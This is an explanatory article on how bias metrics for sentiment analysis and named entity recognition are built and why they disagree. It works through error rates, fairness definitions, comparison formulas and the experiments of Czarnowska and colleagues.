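# Bias metrics for sentiment analysis and named entity recognition: how they differ across attributes and tasks

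## The two tasks and what bias means in each

A bias metric is a number that measures how differently a language system treats text about different groups of people. For example, a tester might run the system on sentences that mention old people and on sentences that mention young people, score the output on each, and combine the scores into one figure. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, have proposed many such metrics, and two of them can give quite different results for the same system. Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, reviewed 146 papers, found 26 metrics that compare a system's performance across groups, and sorted 22 of them into three families. They then tested the metrics on sentiment analysis and named entity recognition. These two tasks are useful to compare because a word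 that signals someone's identity plays a different part in each.

### One sentence, two tasks

Sentiment analysis identifies a writer's attitude towards a topic, product or person, usually as positive, negative or neutral. According to the survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), a system can label a whole document, a sentence, or one aspect of the subject, as when a phone review praises the camera but complains about the battery. Companies use sentiment analysis to monitor brands and sort customer feedback.

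Named entity recognition (NER) finds the names in a text and sorts them by type. *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, which describes a competition whose data researchers still use to train such systems, defines named entities as phrases that contain the names of persons, organizations and locations. In its example sentence, "Ekeus" is a person, "U.N." an organization and "Baghdad" a location.

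For the sentence "The festival in Chad was wonderful", sentiment analysis returns one label, positive. NER returns six labels, one for each word: O, O, O, U-LOC, O, O. O marks a word outside any name, LOC stands for location, and U (for "unit") marks a name that is one word long. "New Zealand" should be labeled B-LOC, L-LOC, for the beginning and the last word of the name. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a simpler tagging scheme that marks only the beginning and the inside of a name. Whatever the tagging scheme, NER amounts to a separate classification decision for every word.

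If a sentence calls Chad "wonderful", replacing "Chad" with "Norway" should change neither the sentiment score nor the label that marks the name as a place. But the two systems can fail in different ways. A sentiment system should ignore the country, because "wonderful" expresses the sentiment, and it makes an error if the country's name lowers the score. An NER system has to identify the country, and it makes an error if it misses "Chad" or tags it as a person, which is understandable because Chad is also a man's first name. A single error doesn't show bias, which, for these metrics, means a pattern of errors that affects some groups more than others.

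### Attributes, groups and identity terms

A sensitive attribute is a category, such as age, by which people may be treated differently. A protected group is a group within that category, such as "old". An identity term is a word, phrase or name that signals the group in a text. The groups below are those Czarnowska and colleagues used.

| Sensitive attribute | Protected groups | Examples of identity terms |
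|---|---|---|
| Age | young, adult, old | "elderly", "young" |
| Disability | thirteen groups, including hearing, sight, mobility and "without" | "deaf", "blind" |
| Nationality | six groups of countries, sorted by GDP | "Chad", "New Zealand" |
| Sexual orientation | asexual, bisexual, heterosexual, homosexual, other | "gay", "straight" |

They also tested gender, race and religion, for a total of seven attributes, all covered by US federal anti-discrimination law. The word "protected" is slightly misleading, because the protected groups also include heterosexual people and people without a disability, who are needed for comparison. The nationality groups are less intuitive, because people don't think of themselves as belonging to the second-poorest sixth of the world's countries. The researchers built those groups to study a particular question about wealth, and grouping countries differently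 would test something else.

Identity terms can also be implicit, as when the name "Anna" suggests a woman. *In the Name of Fairness* (Xiao, Lim and colleagues, 2023), a study of how well software removes names from medical records, took first names that signal race from US mortgage applications, in which applicants state their own race. A name qualified if its link to one racial group exceeded a margin of ten per cent. Implicit terms indicate identity only with some probability, so an "Asian" or "Black" name in a test sentence may belong to someone of another race.

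### What harm is at stake

The harm common to both tasks is worse service for some groups. In *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP*, Dev, Sheng and colleagues (2021) use the term "quality of service" for cases where a model fails to perform equitably for different groups. They note that this can, but does not always, lead to an unfair distribution of resources.

In sentiment analysis, the worry is that a system classifies praise as complaint, or a neutral statement as hostile, because of who is mentioned. *Automated Ableism* (Venkit, Srinath and Wilson, 2023) gives an example from TextBlob, a free software library that scores text from −1 to 1. A sentence stating that a neighbour is a tall person scored 0.00, and changing "tall" to "blind" lowered the score to −0.50. A hotel that ranked its reviews with such a tool could place a contented blind guest among the dissatisfied. Czarnowska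 and colleagues argue that classifying positive sentences about a group as negative is worse than the reverse, because only the first can feed negative stereotypes. Such errors are insulting as well as inaccurate, and Dev and colleagues accordingly list an earlier test of age bias in sentiment tools under disparagement and erasure as well as quality of service.

The clearest harm from bias in NER comes from redaction. To share clinical data under the main US privacy rules, hospitals must mask 18 types of information, including names, and much of the software that does this treats the task as NER. Xiao and colleagues point out that if the software misses one group's names more often, the hospital breaks the rules and members of that group are more exposed to identity theft. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) imagine a company meeting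 transcript that names two employees, Williams and Albanir. In their example, a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, removes Williams but leaves Albanir in because it mistakes the Brazilian name for the country Albania.

Missed names are common enough for this to matter. California requires prosecutors to make a first charging decision from police reports with names and mentions of race or skin colour removed. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) tested redaction software on 1,067 police reports. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, released in April 2026, left at least one name in 66.6% of them. Their own tool, which prosecutors used on at least 119,030 cases in 2025, did so in 2.1%. This measure is strict, since one missed name in a long report counts as a failure. The study doesn't break down its results by group, so it doesn't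 show whether some groups' names are missed more often than others.

The nationality test that Czarnowska and colleagues ran on NER concerns countries rather than people, and the stakes are lower. For example, a search tool built on the system might find a smaller share of the stories about Chad than of those about Norway.

### Counting the errors

Most metrics start from error rates, which all come from one small table of counts. Suppose a sentiment system processes 200 sentences that mention old people.

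| | System labels it positive | System labels it negative |
|---|---|---|
| Truly positive (50) | 40 | 10 |
| Truly negative (150) | 15 | 135 |

The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of true cases that the system misses (10 of 50, or 20%). The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of the other cases that it wrongly labels positive (15 of 150, or 10%). The false discovery rate (FDR) is the share of the system's positive labels that are wrong (15 of 55, or 27%).

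FPR and FDR are calculated by dividing the same 15 mistakes by different totals. If 150 sentences were truly positive and 50 truly negative, and the system still mislabeled the same share of each, it would correctly label 120 sentences positive and wrongly label 5 positive. The FDR would drop from 27% to 4%. Two groups can therefore have very different FDRs even when the system handles their sentences in the same way.

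"Positive" also has a technical meaning here, which is whichever class the tester is looking for. A compliment classified as a complaint is a false positive if the tester is looking for complaints, but a false negative if the tester is looking for compliments. When there are more than two classes, as in NER or in sentiment analysis with a neutral label, Czarnowska and colleagues treat each class in turn as positive and all the others as negative.

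In NER the FPR is nearly useless, because most words are not names. A system that finds ten of the twenty one-word names in a 10,000-word report, and tags ten ordinary words by mistake, has an FPR of only about 0.1%, but its FDR and FNR are both 50%. NER studies therefore tend to report recall (one minus the FNR) and either the FDR or precision (one minus the FDR). F1, a common summary, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, but it helps to see the two separately. On a set of real but unusual names, Pham and colleagues measured a recall of 87% for the small model Llama 3.1 8B and 72% for GPT-5, but the small model often produced names that were not there, and its FDR was 4.5% against 0.02% for GPT-5.

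### Comparing sets of texts, or versions of one text

Group fairness requires equal performance on separate sets of examples, one for each group. A tester might compute F1 on the sentences that contain women's names and again on those that contain men's. The sentences in the two sets need not be similar.

Counterfactual fairness asks what would have happened to the very same sentence if it had mentioned someone else: "I like Anna" against "I like Adam". Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, define it as follows. Let f(x) be the system's score for a text x, and let x′ be any version of x with the identity changed. The system is counterfactually fair if

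|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

for every text and every altered version, where ε is a small tolerance. Their example comes from the detection of abusive comments, a close relative of sentiment analysis. One model gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance.

A system can pass the group fairness test and fail the counterfactual test, or the reverse. For example, a dataset might mention blind people only in hotel reviews and deaf people only in restaurant reviews. A system that gets every one of these reviews right has perfect group fairness. It might still get a hotel review that mentions a deaf guest badly wrong, but the group metric would not detect this because the data contains no such review. Another system might give the same output whichever group a review mentions, but be right about hotels and wrong about restaurants. It would pass the counterfactual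 test but be less accurate on the reviews that mention deaf people.

One difficulty with counterfactual tests is that some pairs should not get the same result. Garg and colleagues give the example of "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". Only the first is a common insult, and forcing the two scores together could hurt the group it targets. In NER, replacing the person's name in "Jordan was late for dinner" with "Norway" changes the right answer or leaves a sentence with no sensible answer.

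They also describe an easy way to pass a bias test, which they call blindness. It replaces every identity term with one placeholder before the system processes the text. A sentiment system can still work after this change, although it may still pick up on other words that tend to accompany the group. Blindness doesn't work for NER because it deletes the names the system is meant to find.

### Equal rates, or equal success

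Group fairness still leaves open which quantity should be equal. Two answers dominate, and both come from work on decisions such as loans.

Demographic parity asks for equal rates of positive answers, whatever the truth:

- Of 100 reviews that mention old people, the system labels 60 positive.
- Of 100 reviews that mention young people, it also labels 60 positive.

Equality of opportunity asks for equal success on the true cases. Here is the same system on the same reviews:

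- Of the reviews that mention old people, 80 are truly positive and the system recognises 60 of them (75%).
- Of the reviews that mention young people, 60 are truly positive and it recognises all 60 (100%).

So the system satisfies demographic parity but fails equality of opportunity. A flawless system would label 80 reviews positive for one group and 60 for the other, so it would satisfy equality of opportunity but fail demographic parity. In symbols, with A for the group, Y for the truth and Ŷ for the system's answer, demographic parity requires Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A) to be the same for every group. Equality of opportunity requires Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A, Y = 1) to be the same for every group, which is equivalent to an equal FNR. Equalized odds is stricter and also requires an equal FPR.

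Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equal opportunity because demographic parity has two defects. Demographic parity lets a bank choose carefully among applicants from one group and carelessly among those from another, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each. It also rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups repay at different rates. Equal opportunity requires that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to.

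Demographic parity is easier to justify when the positive prediction is itself a benefit, such as a job offer. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) relates it to the US employment regulator's "four-fifths rule", under which each group's selection rate must be at least 80% of the highest group's. No group is entitled to a fixed share of positive sentiment labels, so equality of opportunity is the more natural requirement for most purposes in sentiment analysis.

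Demographic parity and equality of opportunity differ less on artificial test sentences, because the tester can give every group the same number of positive and negative sentences, so that a perfect system satisfies both. An imperfect system can still satisfy one and not the other. Suppose each group has 20 positive and 20 negative sentences, and a system mislabels 5 of each for one group. It still labels 20 of that group's sentences positive, the same number as if it had made no mistakes. The errors therefore don't affect demographic parity, although the FNR is 25%. Czarnowska and colleagues found that restricting a metric to sentences of one true class, which turns a test of demographic parity into a test of equality of opportunity, helped to show where the bias lay.

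### Measuring the output or the model

Everything so far concerns what a system does in a task, which is what extrinsic metrics measure. Intrinsic metrics examine the model itself, outside any task, using either its internal representations or the probabilities it assigns to words. The best-known intrinsic metric, WEAT, uses the lists of numbers that represent words in a model to measure whether the words for one group are closer to pleasant words than the words for another group are. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) makes the same distinction for LLMs, between bias in the representations and bias in the outputs.

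Intrinsic metrics are convenient because they need no task or labelled test data, but their link to harm is weak. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), a critique of how researchers measure gender bias, argues that extrinsic metrics can capture both unfair portrayals of a group and unfair distributions of resources, whereas intrinsic metrics can capture only unfair portrayals, and only in some cases. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) compared intrinsic scores with bias in applications across hundreds of trained models and found no reliable correlation. Czarnowska and colleagues gave that result as their reason for studying only extrinsic metrics.

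## How a bias metric is built

Two testers can find the same errors in the same sentiment system and still report different amounts of bias, because they combine the errors in different ways. To describe these differences precisely, Czarnowska and colleagues looked for a common structure in the 26 metrics from their review. They took the papers from an earlier survey and kept metrics that applied to the output of a real task and compared two or more groups. They left out metrics that depend on the system predicting someone's gender, race or other sensitive attribute, as an image captioner does when it calls the person in a photo a woman.

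Twenty-two of the metrics have been sorted into three families, each with its own general formula. The formulas differ in which sets of sentences they compare, and the remaining differences between metrics come from what the tester plugs into the formulas.

### The parts of a metric

Every metric in the framework has a scoring function and a comparison function. The scoring function, φ, turns a set of sentences into a score. The score can be a single number, such as the false negative rate (FNR) on all sentences that mention old people, or a set of numbers, such as the probability of "positive" that the system gives to each of those sentences. The comparison function, d, turns the scores of two or more groups into one number. Usually d is the absolute difference |x − y|, but it can also be a ratio, a range or something more complex.

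Most metrics add up the results of several comparisons and divide the total by a normalising factor, N, which should normally equal the number of comparisons. Some metrics compare each group with a background rather than with another group, so the tester also has to choose the background.

Scoring functions also differ in how much of the system's output they use. Czarnowska and colleagues call a metric prediction-based if it uses only the final labels, and probability-based if it uses the probabilities the system assigns to them. Suppose a system gives a 95% probability of "positive" to a review that mentions a young guest, and 55% to the same review with an old guest. Both reviews get the label "positive", so a prediction-based metric shows no difference, while a probability-based one shows a gap of 0.40. In the framework, 13 of the 16 group metrics are prediction-based, and all six counterfactual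 metrics are probability-based.

These terms are easy to confuse with the ones in *Choose Your Lenses*, which uses "extrinsic prediction" for metrics that need no correct labels and "extrinsic performance" for metrics that do. Czarnowska and colleagues class a gap in FNR as prediction-based, but it counts as extrinsic performance in *Choose Your Lenses* because calculating an FNR requires correct labels.

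### Five numbers from the same errors

Suppose a tester has 300 truly positive sentences, of which 100 each mention young people, adults and old people. The system misses 5, 5 and 20 of them respectively, so the FNRs are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.20. The overall FNR is 30 out of 300, or 0.10.

| What the tester reports | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Summed difference from the overall rate | 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.10 | 0.20 |
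| Average difference from the overall rate | 0.20 / 3 | 0.067 |
| Mean gap between pairs of groups | (0 + 0.15 + 0.15) / 3 | 0.10 |
| Range | 0.20 − 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Ratio of the old group to the rest | 0.20 / 0.05 | 4 |

All five results correctly describe the same 30 missed sentences, so a reported bias of 0.20 means little unless the reader knows which calculation produced it.

### Pairs, backgrounds and all groups at once

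A pairwise comparison metric takes every possible pair of groups, compares their scores and averages the results:

(1/N) Σ d(φ(Sᵢ), φ(Sⱼ)), summed over all pairs of groups i and j

Here Sᵢ is the set of test sentences that mention group i, and N is normally the number of pairs, which is three for three groups and fifteen for six. The formula suits a tester who wants to know whether and how much the groups differ, for example whether a system handles sentences about cognitive disabilities, mobility impairments and no disability equally well. With the FNR as the score and the absolute difference as the comparison, the formula gives the 0.10 in the table, which means that two groups differ in FNR by ten percentage points on average.

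A background comparison metric sets each group against a reference:

(1/N) Σ d(φ(Bₜ), φ(Sₜ)), summed over all groups t

Bₜ is the background for group t, and N is normally the number of groups. To test whether the system does worse on some groups than it does in general, the tester uses the whole test set as the background, which gives the 0.067 in the table. To test whether it does worse on disadvantaged groups than on a privileged one, the tester uses the sentences about the privileged group as the background and leaves that group out of the sum. If adults are the privileged group, the differences are 0 for young people and 0.15 for old people, which average 0.075.

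An average doesn't show which group is responsible, so the framework includes a version that drops the sum and the N and gives a separate result for each group. The ratio of 4 is one of these results, and its background is everyone outside the group. The young and adult groups would each get 0.05 / 0.125, or 0.4.

The most influential background metrics are the equality differences of Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*. They had trained a model to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages, and it gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments in the training data but in only 0.5% of all comments, so the model had learned to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity. To measure the problem, they filled templates with many identity terms,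 which produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. They then calculated

Σ |FPR − FPRₜ| and Σ |FNR − FNRₜ|

over all the identity terms t. Each term was a group of its own, so "gay" and "homosexual" counted separately. Neither formula divides by anything (N = 1), as with the 0.20 in the table, so the total tends to grow as the list of terms gets longer.

Error rates also require a threshold, the score above which a comment counts as toxic. For each model, Dixon and colleagues used the threshold at which its false positive and false negative rates were equal on ordinary comments. A different threshold would have changed the error rates and therefore the equality differences.

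The third formula, for multi-group comparison, has no sum, because the comparison function takes the scores of all the groups together:

d(φ(S₁), φ(S₂), …, φ(Sₖ)), for k groups

The comparison function can be the range, which is 0.15 in the example, or the standard deviation, which is about 0.07. A multi-group metric is a useful first check on whether a sensitive attribute affects the system. If it does, the tester needs another metric to identify which groups are affected.

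### Counterfactual versions

The same three formulas work for counterfactual metrics, but the tester makes the comparison separately for each source sentence and then averages over the sentences. Let xₜ be the versions of a source sentence x that mention group t, and let n be the number of source sentences:

- Pairwise: (1/n) Σₓ (1/N) Σ d(φ(xᵢ), φ(xⱼ))
- Background: (1/n) Σₓ (1/N) Σ d(φ(Bₜ), φ(xₜ))
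- Multi-group: (1/n) Σₓ d(φ(x₁), φ(x₂), …, φ(xₖ))

The inner sums run over pairs of groups or over groups, as before. The tester can use the original sentence, before any change to the identity term, as the background.

Comparing versions of the same sentence can reveal differences that cancel out across a test set. Suppose a system gives one template a 0.9 probability of being positive when it mentions old people and 0.7 when it mentions young people, and gives another template 0.6 and 0.8, respectively. Both groups average 0.75, so a group metric that compares averages gives 0. The counterfactual version gives 0.2, because changing the group moved each sentence's score by 0.2.

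Garg and colleagues use a background comparison of this kind, which they call the counterfactual token fairness gap. For a comment x, the gap is the average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over all altered versions x′, where f is the model's predicted probability that the comment is toxic. For their sentences about gay and straight people, which scored 98% and 2%, the gap is 0.96. The gap for a dataset is the average over all comments that contain an identity term to replace. They calculated it separately for toxic and non-toxic comments and concentrated on the non-toxic ones, because replacing the identity term in a toxic comment is more likely to change the correct label. Sentences made from templates have no original version to serve as a background, so Czarnowska and colleagues converted this metric into a pairwise one for their tests.

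Counterfactual metrics don't have to start from templates or from groups. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, took 1,000 real comments from each of four online sources and replaced a "he" or "she" in each comment with the names of controversial public figures. They summarised the effect in three ways:

- Perturbation score sensitivity is the average change in the score when one particular name replaces the pronoun.
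- Perturbation score deviation is the standard deviation of a sentence's scores across all the names, averaged over the sentences.
- Perturbation score range is the gap between a sentence's highest and lowest scores, again averaged over the sentences.

The toxicity model that Prabhakaran and colleagues tested scored "I hate Justin Timberlake" at 0.90, and the same sentence at 0.80 with Katy Perry's name, 0.74 with Taylor Swift's and 0.69 with Rihanna's. For this sentence the range is 0.21 and the standard deviation about 0.08. Across the real comments, the average range was 0.10 to 0.12 for toxicity and 0.36 to 0.42 for sentiment, depending on the source. Prabhakaran and colleagues concluded that the sentiment model was much more sensitive to names. Part of the difference is due to scale, since sentiment scores run from −1 to 1 and toxicity scores only from 0 to 1. Halving the sentiment figures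 to correct for this gives 0.18 to 0.21, so their conclusion holds, but the difference is smaller.

In the original paper, score sensitivity can be positive or negative. Some names raised the toxicity scores of Reddit comments by more than 0.03 on average, and others lowered them by almost 0.02. The 2021 framework's version uses the absolute difference, so it measures the size of the effect but not its direction.

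### Comparing whole sets of scores

If the score for each group is a set of probabilities, the tester can't simply subtract one from the other. Two comparison functions in the framework deal with this, the Wasserstein-1 distance and the Mann-Whitney statistic. Both are easiest to follow on a very small example. Take four truly positive sentences:

- The two that mention old people get probabilities of "positive" of 0.5 and 0.7.
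- The two that mention other people get 0.6 and 0.9.

The Wasserstein-1 distance is the smallest average distance by which one set of scores must move to match the other. Matching the scores in order, from lowest to highest, gives this minimum. For example, if one set is 0.5 and 0.7 and the other is 0.6 and 0.9, then 0.5 moves to 0.6 and 0.7 moves to 0.9, so the distance is (0.1 + 0.2) / 2, or 0.15. If the sets differ in size, the same method works, but a score's weight may be split between matches.

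In *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019) proved that the Wasserstein-1 distance is also the average gap between the two groups' rates of positive labels when a threshold is chosen at random between 0 and 1 and every score above it is labelled positive. In the example, a threshold between 0.5 and 0.6 makes half of the old group positive and all of the others, a gap of 0.5. Between 0.7 and 0.9, none of the old group is positive and half of the others are, so the gap is also 0.5. At all other thresholds the rates are equal. The average is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2, which is 0.15 as before. A distance of zero therefore means that demographic parity holds at every threshold, which Jiang and colleagues call strong demographic parity.

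*Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) proposes two metrics for generated text, both based on this distance. The metrics compare sets of scores because a language model can continue the same prompt in many ways. In one test, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, wrote 1,000 continuations of a sentence about a friend who is a baker and 1,000 of the same sentence about an accountant. Sentiment software rated the baker's continuations as more positive, and the distance between the two sets of ratings was 0.13.

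One of their metrics, average individual fairness, is the mean distance between the scores for versions of the same prompt, across all pairs of groups and all prompts. The other, average group fairness, is the mean distance between each group's scores and the scores of the whole test set. Despite their names, both metrics rise as the system becomes less fair. A sentiment classifier gives only one score per sentence, so for individual fairness Czarnowska and colleagues form each set of scores from sentences with different identity terms for the same group, such as "I like Anna", "I like Mary" and "I like Liz".

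The Mann-Whitney statistic uses only the order of the scores. Every score in one set is paired with every score in the other, and the statistic is the number of pairs in which the score from the first set is higher. In the example, the sentence about other people scores higher in three of the four pairs, and the exception is 0.6 against 0.7.

Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text*, turned this count into the average equality gap:

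½ − (share of pairs in which the background sentence scores higher)

The background is every sentence outside the group. The positive average equality gap uses only truly positive sentences and the negative one uses only truly negative sentences, so the two correspond to the two halves of equalized odds. In the example, the gap is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25. The gap can range from −0.5 to 0.5, and a negative value means that the group tends to score lower than the background.

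The two comparison functions can give different impressions of how serious a difference is. If the 0.9 in the example drops to 0.71, the order of the scores stays the same and the average equality gap stays at −0.25, but the Wasserstein-1 distance falls from 0.15 to 0.055. The average equality gap measures how consistently one group scores below another, however small the difference.

The average equality gap can also miss a real difference. Suppose the positive sentences about old people score 0.5 and 0.8, and the others 0.6 and 0.7. Each group has the higher score in two of the four pairs, so the gap is 0. At a threshold of 0.55, however, the system misses half of the sentences about old people and none of the others. Borkan and colleagues prove that a gap of 0 guarantees equality of opportunity at some threshold, but not at all of them. In this example it holds at 0.65, where each group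 has one sentence above the threshold. The Wasserstein-1 distance is 0.1, so it does detect the difference.

The table shows where these metrics belong in the framework.

| Metric | Type of comparison | Score | Comparison function |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive and false negative equality difference | Group, background (whole test set) | FPR or FNR | Absolute difference, summed |
| Positive and negative average equality gap | Group, background (everyone else), one result per group | Probabilities on sentences of one true class | ½ minus the share of pairs |
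| Average group fairness | Group, background (whole test set) | Probabilities on all sentences | Wasserstein-1 |
| Average individual fairness | Counterfactual, pairwise | Probabilities on versions of one sentence | Wasserstein-1 |
| Counterfactual token fairness gap | Counterfactual, background (original sentence) | One probability | Absolute difference |
| Perturbation score sensitivity | Counterfactual, background (original sentence), one result per group | One probability | Absolute difference |
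| Perturbation score deviation | Counterfactual, multi-group | One probability | Standard deviation |
| Perturbation score range | Counterfactual, multi-group | One probability | Range |

### Metrics that do not fit

Four of the 26 metrics don't follow any of the three formulas. Two of these, from Borkan and colleagues, use the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. BPSN (background positive, subgroup negative) takes the positive examples from the background and the negative ones from the group. The BPSN AUC is low if a toxicity model scores harmless comments about gay people above real insults aimed at others. BNSP takes the positive examples from the group and the negative ones from the background. The framework requires the same scoring function for the group and the background, but these metrics use truly negative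 examples from one and truly positive examples from the other. Czarnowska and colleagues note that both would fit as background comparisons without that requirement.

Another exception is perturbation label distance, from Prabhakaran and colleagues. It tracks which sentences change their label. Suppose a model marks ten comments as toxic, then marks ten again after a name replaces the pronoun, and eight comments are in both sets. Twelve comments were marked toxic at least once, and four of them changed label, so the distance is 4/12, or 0.33. This change might not show up at all in an error rate, because the number of toxic labels is ten both times. In their tests, the distance was between 0.10 and 0.40, depending on the threshold. The last of the four, called Π, comes from a study of software that guesses people's occupations from their online biographies.

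The count of 26 omits pinned AUC, which Dixon and colleagues also proposed. It is the AUC on a mixture of the comments about one group and an equal number drawn from the whole test set. Borkan and colleagues, several of whom had worked on pinned AUC, report that it is unreliable when some groups have a larger share of toxic comments than others.

### Metrics for two groups only

Many of the 22 metrics originally compared two groups, typically men and women, or white and non-white people. *Style Pooling* (2021) compares two age groups. Its test system reads a blog and guesses whether the author is a student. The metric is the share of teenage students the system identifies correctly minus the same share for adult students, so a positive result means the system recognises teenage students better.

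The sign of a difference is useful with two groups, but with three, the average difference depends on the order of subtraction, even when the system does not change. With the same FNRs of 0.05 for young, 0.05 for adult and 0.20 for old, subtracting the later group from the earlier one in each pair gives 0, −0.15 and −0.15, which average −0.10. Reversing the order of the groups gives an average of +0.10. If the tester subtracts old from young but adult from old, the two differences cancel and the average is 0.

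A pairwise metric can therefore handle more than two groups only if its comparison function gives the same result in either order, as the absolute difference does. Seven of the 22 metrics don't meet this condition. Six are signed differences in accuracy, true positive rate, F1, recall, average score and a measure of how well a system parses grammar, and the seventh is a ratio of one group's score to the other's. Background metrics don't need to meet it because the group and the background have fixed places in the formula, so the average equality gaps can keep their sign and still cover any number of groups.

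### From two classes to three

The other 15 metrics can handle any number of groups, but 11 of them have definitions that cover only two classes, such as toxic and non-toxic. To cover a third class, such as neutral, the tester applies the prediction-based ones to each class against the rest, as described earlier. Suppose a system processes 60 sentences that mention old people, 20 of each class:

| | Labels it positive | Labels it neutral | Labels it negative |
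|---|---|---|---|
| Truly positive (20) | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| Truly neutral (20) | 2 | 17 | 1 |
| Truly negative (20) | 0 | 2 | 18 |

To test the positive class, the tester merges neutral and negative into "not positive". The system misses 4 of the 20 positive sentences, so the FNR is 20%. It labels 2 of the other 40 sentences as positive, so the FPR is 5%. The same procedure gives an FNR of 15% for neutral and 10% for negative. The tester repeats this for every group and then compares the groups one class at a time, so a single metric produces three bias scores.

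Merging the classes loses some information. The FNR for the positive class counts praise labelled neutral and praise labelled negative as the same mistake, although the second is worse. If all four missed sentences had been labelled negative, the FNR for the positive class would still be 20%, but the FPR for the negative class would rise from 5% to 12.5%, which a tester who reports only the positive class would not see.

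For most probability-based metrics, the tester uses the probability of the class under test. The three perturbation scores need no change, because the framework defines them with the probability of the correct class for each sentence. They give one result for all the classes together, but that result is harder to interpret. If changing the country in a sentence lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.9 to 0.7, the prediction becomes less positive or less negative, depending on which class is correct. Using the correct class also departs from the original method. Prabhakaran and colleagues used unlabelled comments, so they always took the score for one fixed class, such as toxic.

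For NER, which labels each word, the tester needs one further step but again measures bias for each class separately.

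## How each design choice changes the reported bias

Czarnowska and colleagues tested the metrics on three models built from the language model RoBERTa. One sorts sentiment into two classes, another sorts it into three, and the third recognizes named entities. For each sensitive attribute, the sentiment test had 60 templates, 20 each for positive, neutral and negative sentences. The researchers applied all the metrics to the same outputs, so when two metrics give different results for a model, the difference comes from their design.

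### Which errors count

The scoring function probably matters most. On gender, the two-class model's most affected group was "cis" (cisgender, meaning people whose gender matches the sex they were assigned at birth). The class under test was "positive", so false negatives were positive sentences that the model labelled negative. The false negative equality difference showed marked bias for this group, but the false positive equality difference showed none, so a tester who reported only false positives would have missed the problem.

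One possible explanation is that the word "cis" lowers the probability of "positive" in every sentence. Some positive sentences would then fall below the threshold and be mislabeled, while negative sentences, already below it, would keep the right label. An unchanged false positive rate therefore doesn't prove that the word has no effect on negative sentences. The tester needs the probabilities to check that.

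### Labels or probabilities

In the two-class model, probability-based metrics showed differences that the labels did not for "aab", a group whose identity terms include AMAB ("assigned male at birth"). The same happened for female and male names in the three-class model.

Whether such a gap matters depends on how people use the scores. If a company looks only at the labels, no customer is affected. If it ranks messages by score, or later changes the threshold, the gap can lead it to treat customers differently. For the review that scored 95% with a young guest and 55% with an old one, raising the threshold from 50% to 60% would change only the second label. Czarnowska and colleagues recommend using at least one metric of each kind.

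### All examples or one true class

Czarnowska and colleagues calculated average group fairness separately for truly positive and truly negative sentences, and found the two-class model's gender differences only in the positive ones. This counts against the explanation that "cis" lowers the score of every sentence, although a probability already close to zero cannot fall much further.

Using all the examples, as the original metric does, can also make a difference look smaller. If an identity term lowers the score of positive sentences by 0.10 and does not change the score of negative sentences, the average drop over equal numbers of both is 0.05. The dilution is worse in NER because most words are not part of a name.

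Using one class leaves fewer examples. *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) describes a test of software that guesses people's occupations. With the smallest sample, the software labelled only 41 people in the test set as surgeons, compared with 903 for the largest. Gender gaps in the true positive rate were so unstable in small samples that it was impossible to predict which gender a given sample would favour. The gap between the shares of men and women labelled as surgeons was steadier because it uses everyone in the test set, and the study recommends it for small datasets. But that gap measures demographic parity, not whether the software correctly identifies male and female surgeons at equal rates.

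### Ratio or difference

Ratios can exaggerate a small gap between two low error rates. FNRs of 0.05 and 0.20 have a ratio of 4, and so do FNRs of 0.001 and 0.004, but the first pair differs by 15 percentage points and the second by 0.3. Czarnowska and colleagues saw this with female and male names in the two-class model, and they advise against reporting a ratio without the original rates.

Ratios also depend on whether the tester counts errors or successes. A system that misses 5% of one group's positive sentences and 20% of another's recognises 95% and 80%. The ratio of the error rates is 4, while the ratio of the success rates is 0.84, which sounds much less serious, but the difference is 15 percentage points in both cases.

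The choice can even reverse a ranking. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026), in *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*, compared published results for five face recognition systems. These are the results for two of the systems on white faces:

| | Women recognised | Men recognised | Difference | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 76.67% | 86.22% | 9.56 points | 1.69 |
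| System 5 | 95.78% | 98.78% | 3.00 points | 3.46 |

System 5 is the least biased of the five by the difference but the most biased by the ratio, and the reverse is true of system 1. System 5 makes far fewer mistakes for both sexes, but a larger share of its mistakes affect women. As systems improve and error rates approach zero, a few extra errors can change the ratio greatly.

A difference in error rates suits a tester who wants to know how many extra people are affected. A ratio is better for comparing one person's risk with another's, but only if there are enough errors to estimate both rates well.

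### Signs and totals

Of the metrics in the experiments, only the positive and negative average equality gaps keep their sign. They showed that the model rated sentences about cis people as less positive than sentences about other groups.

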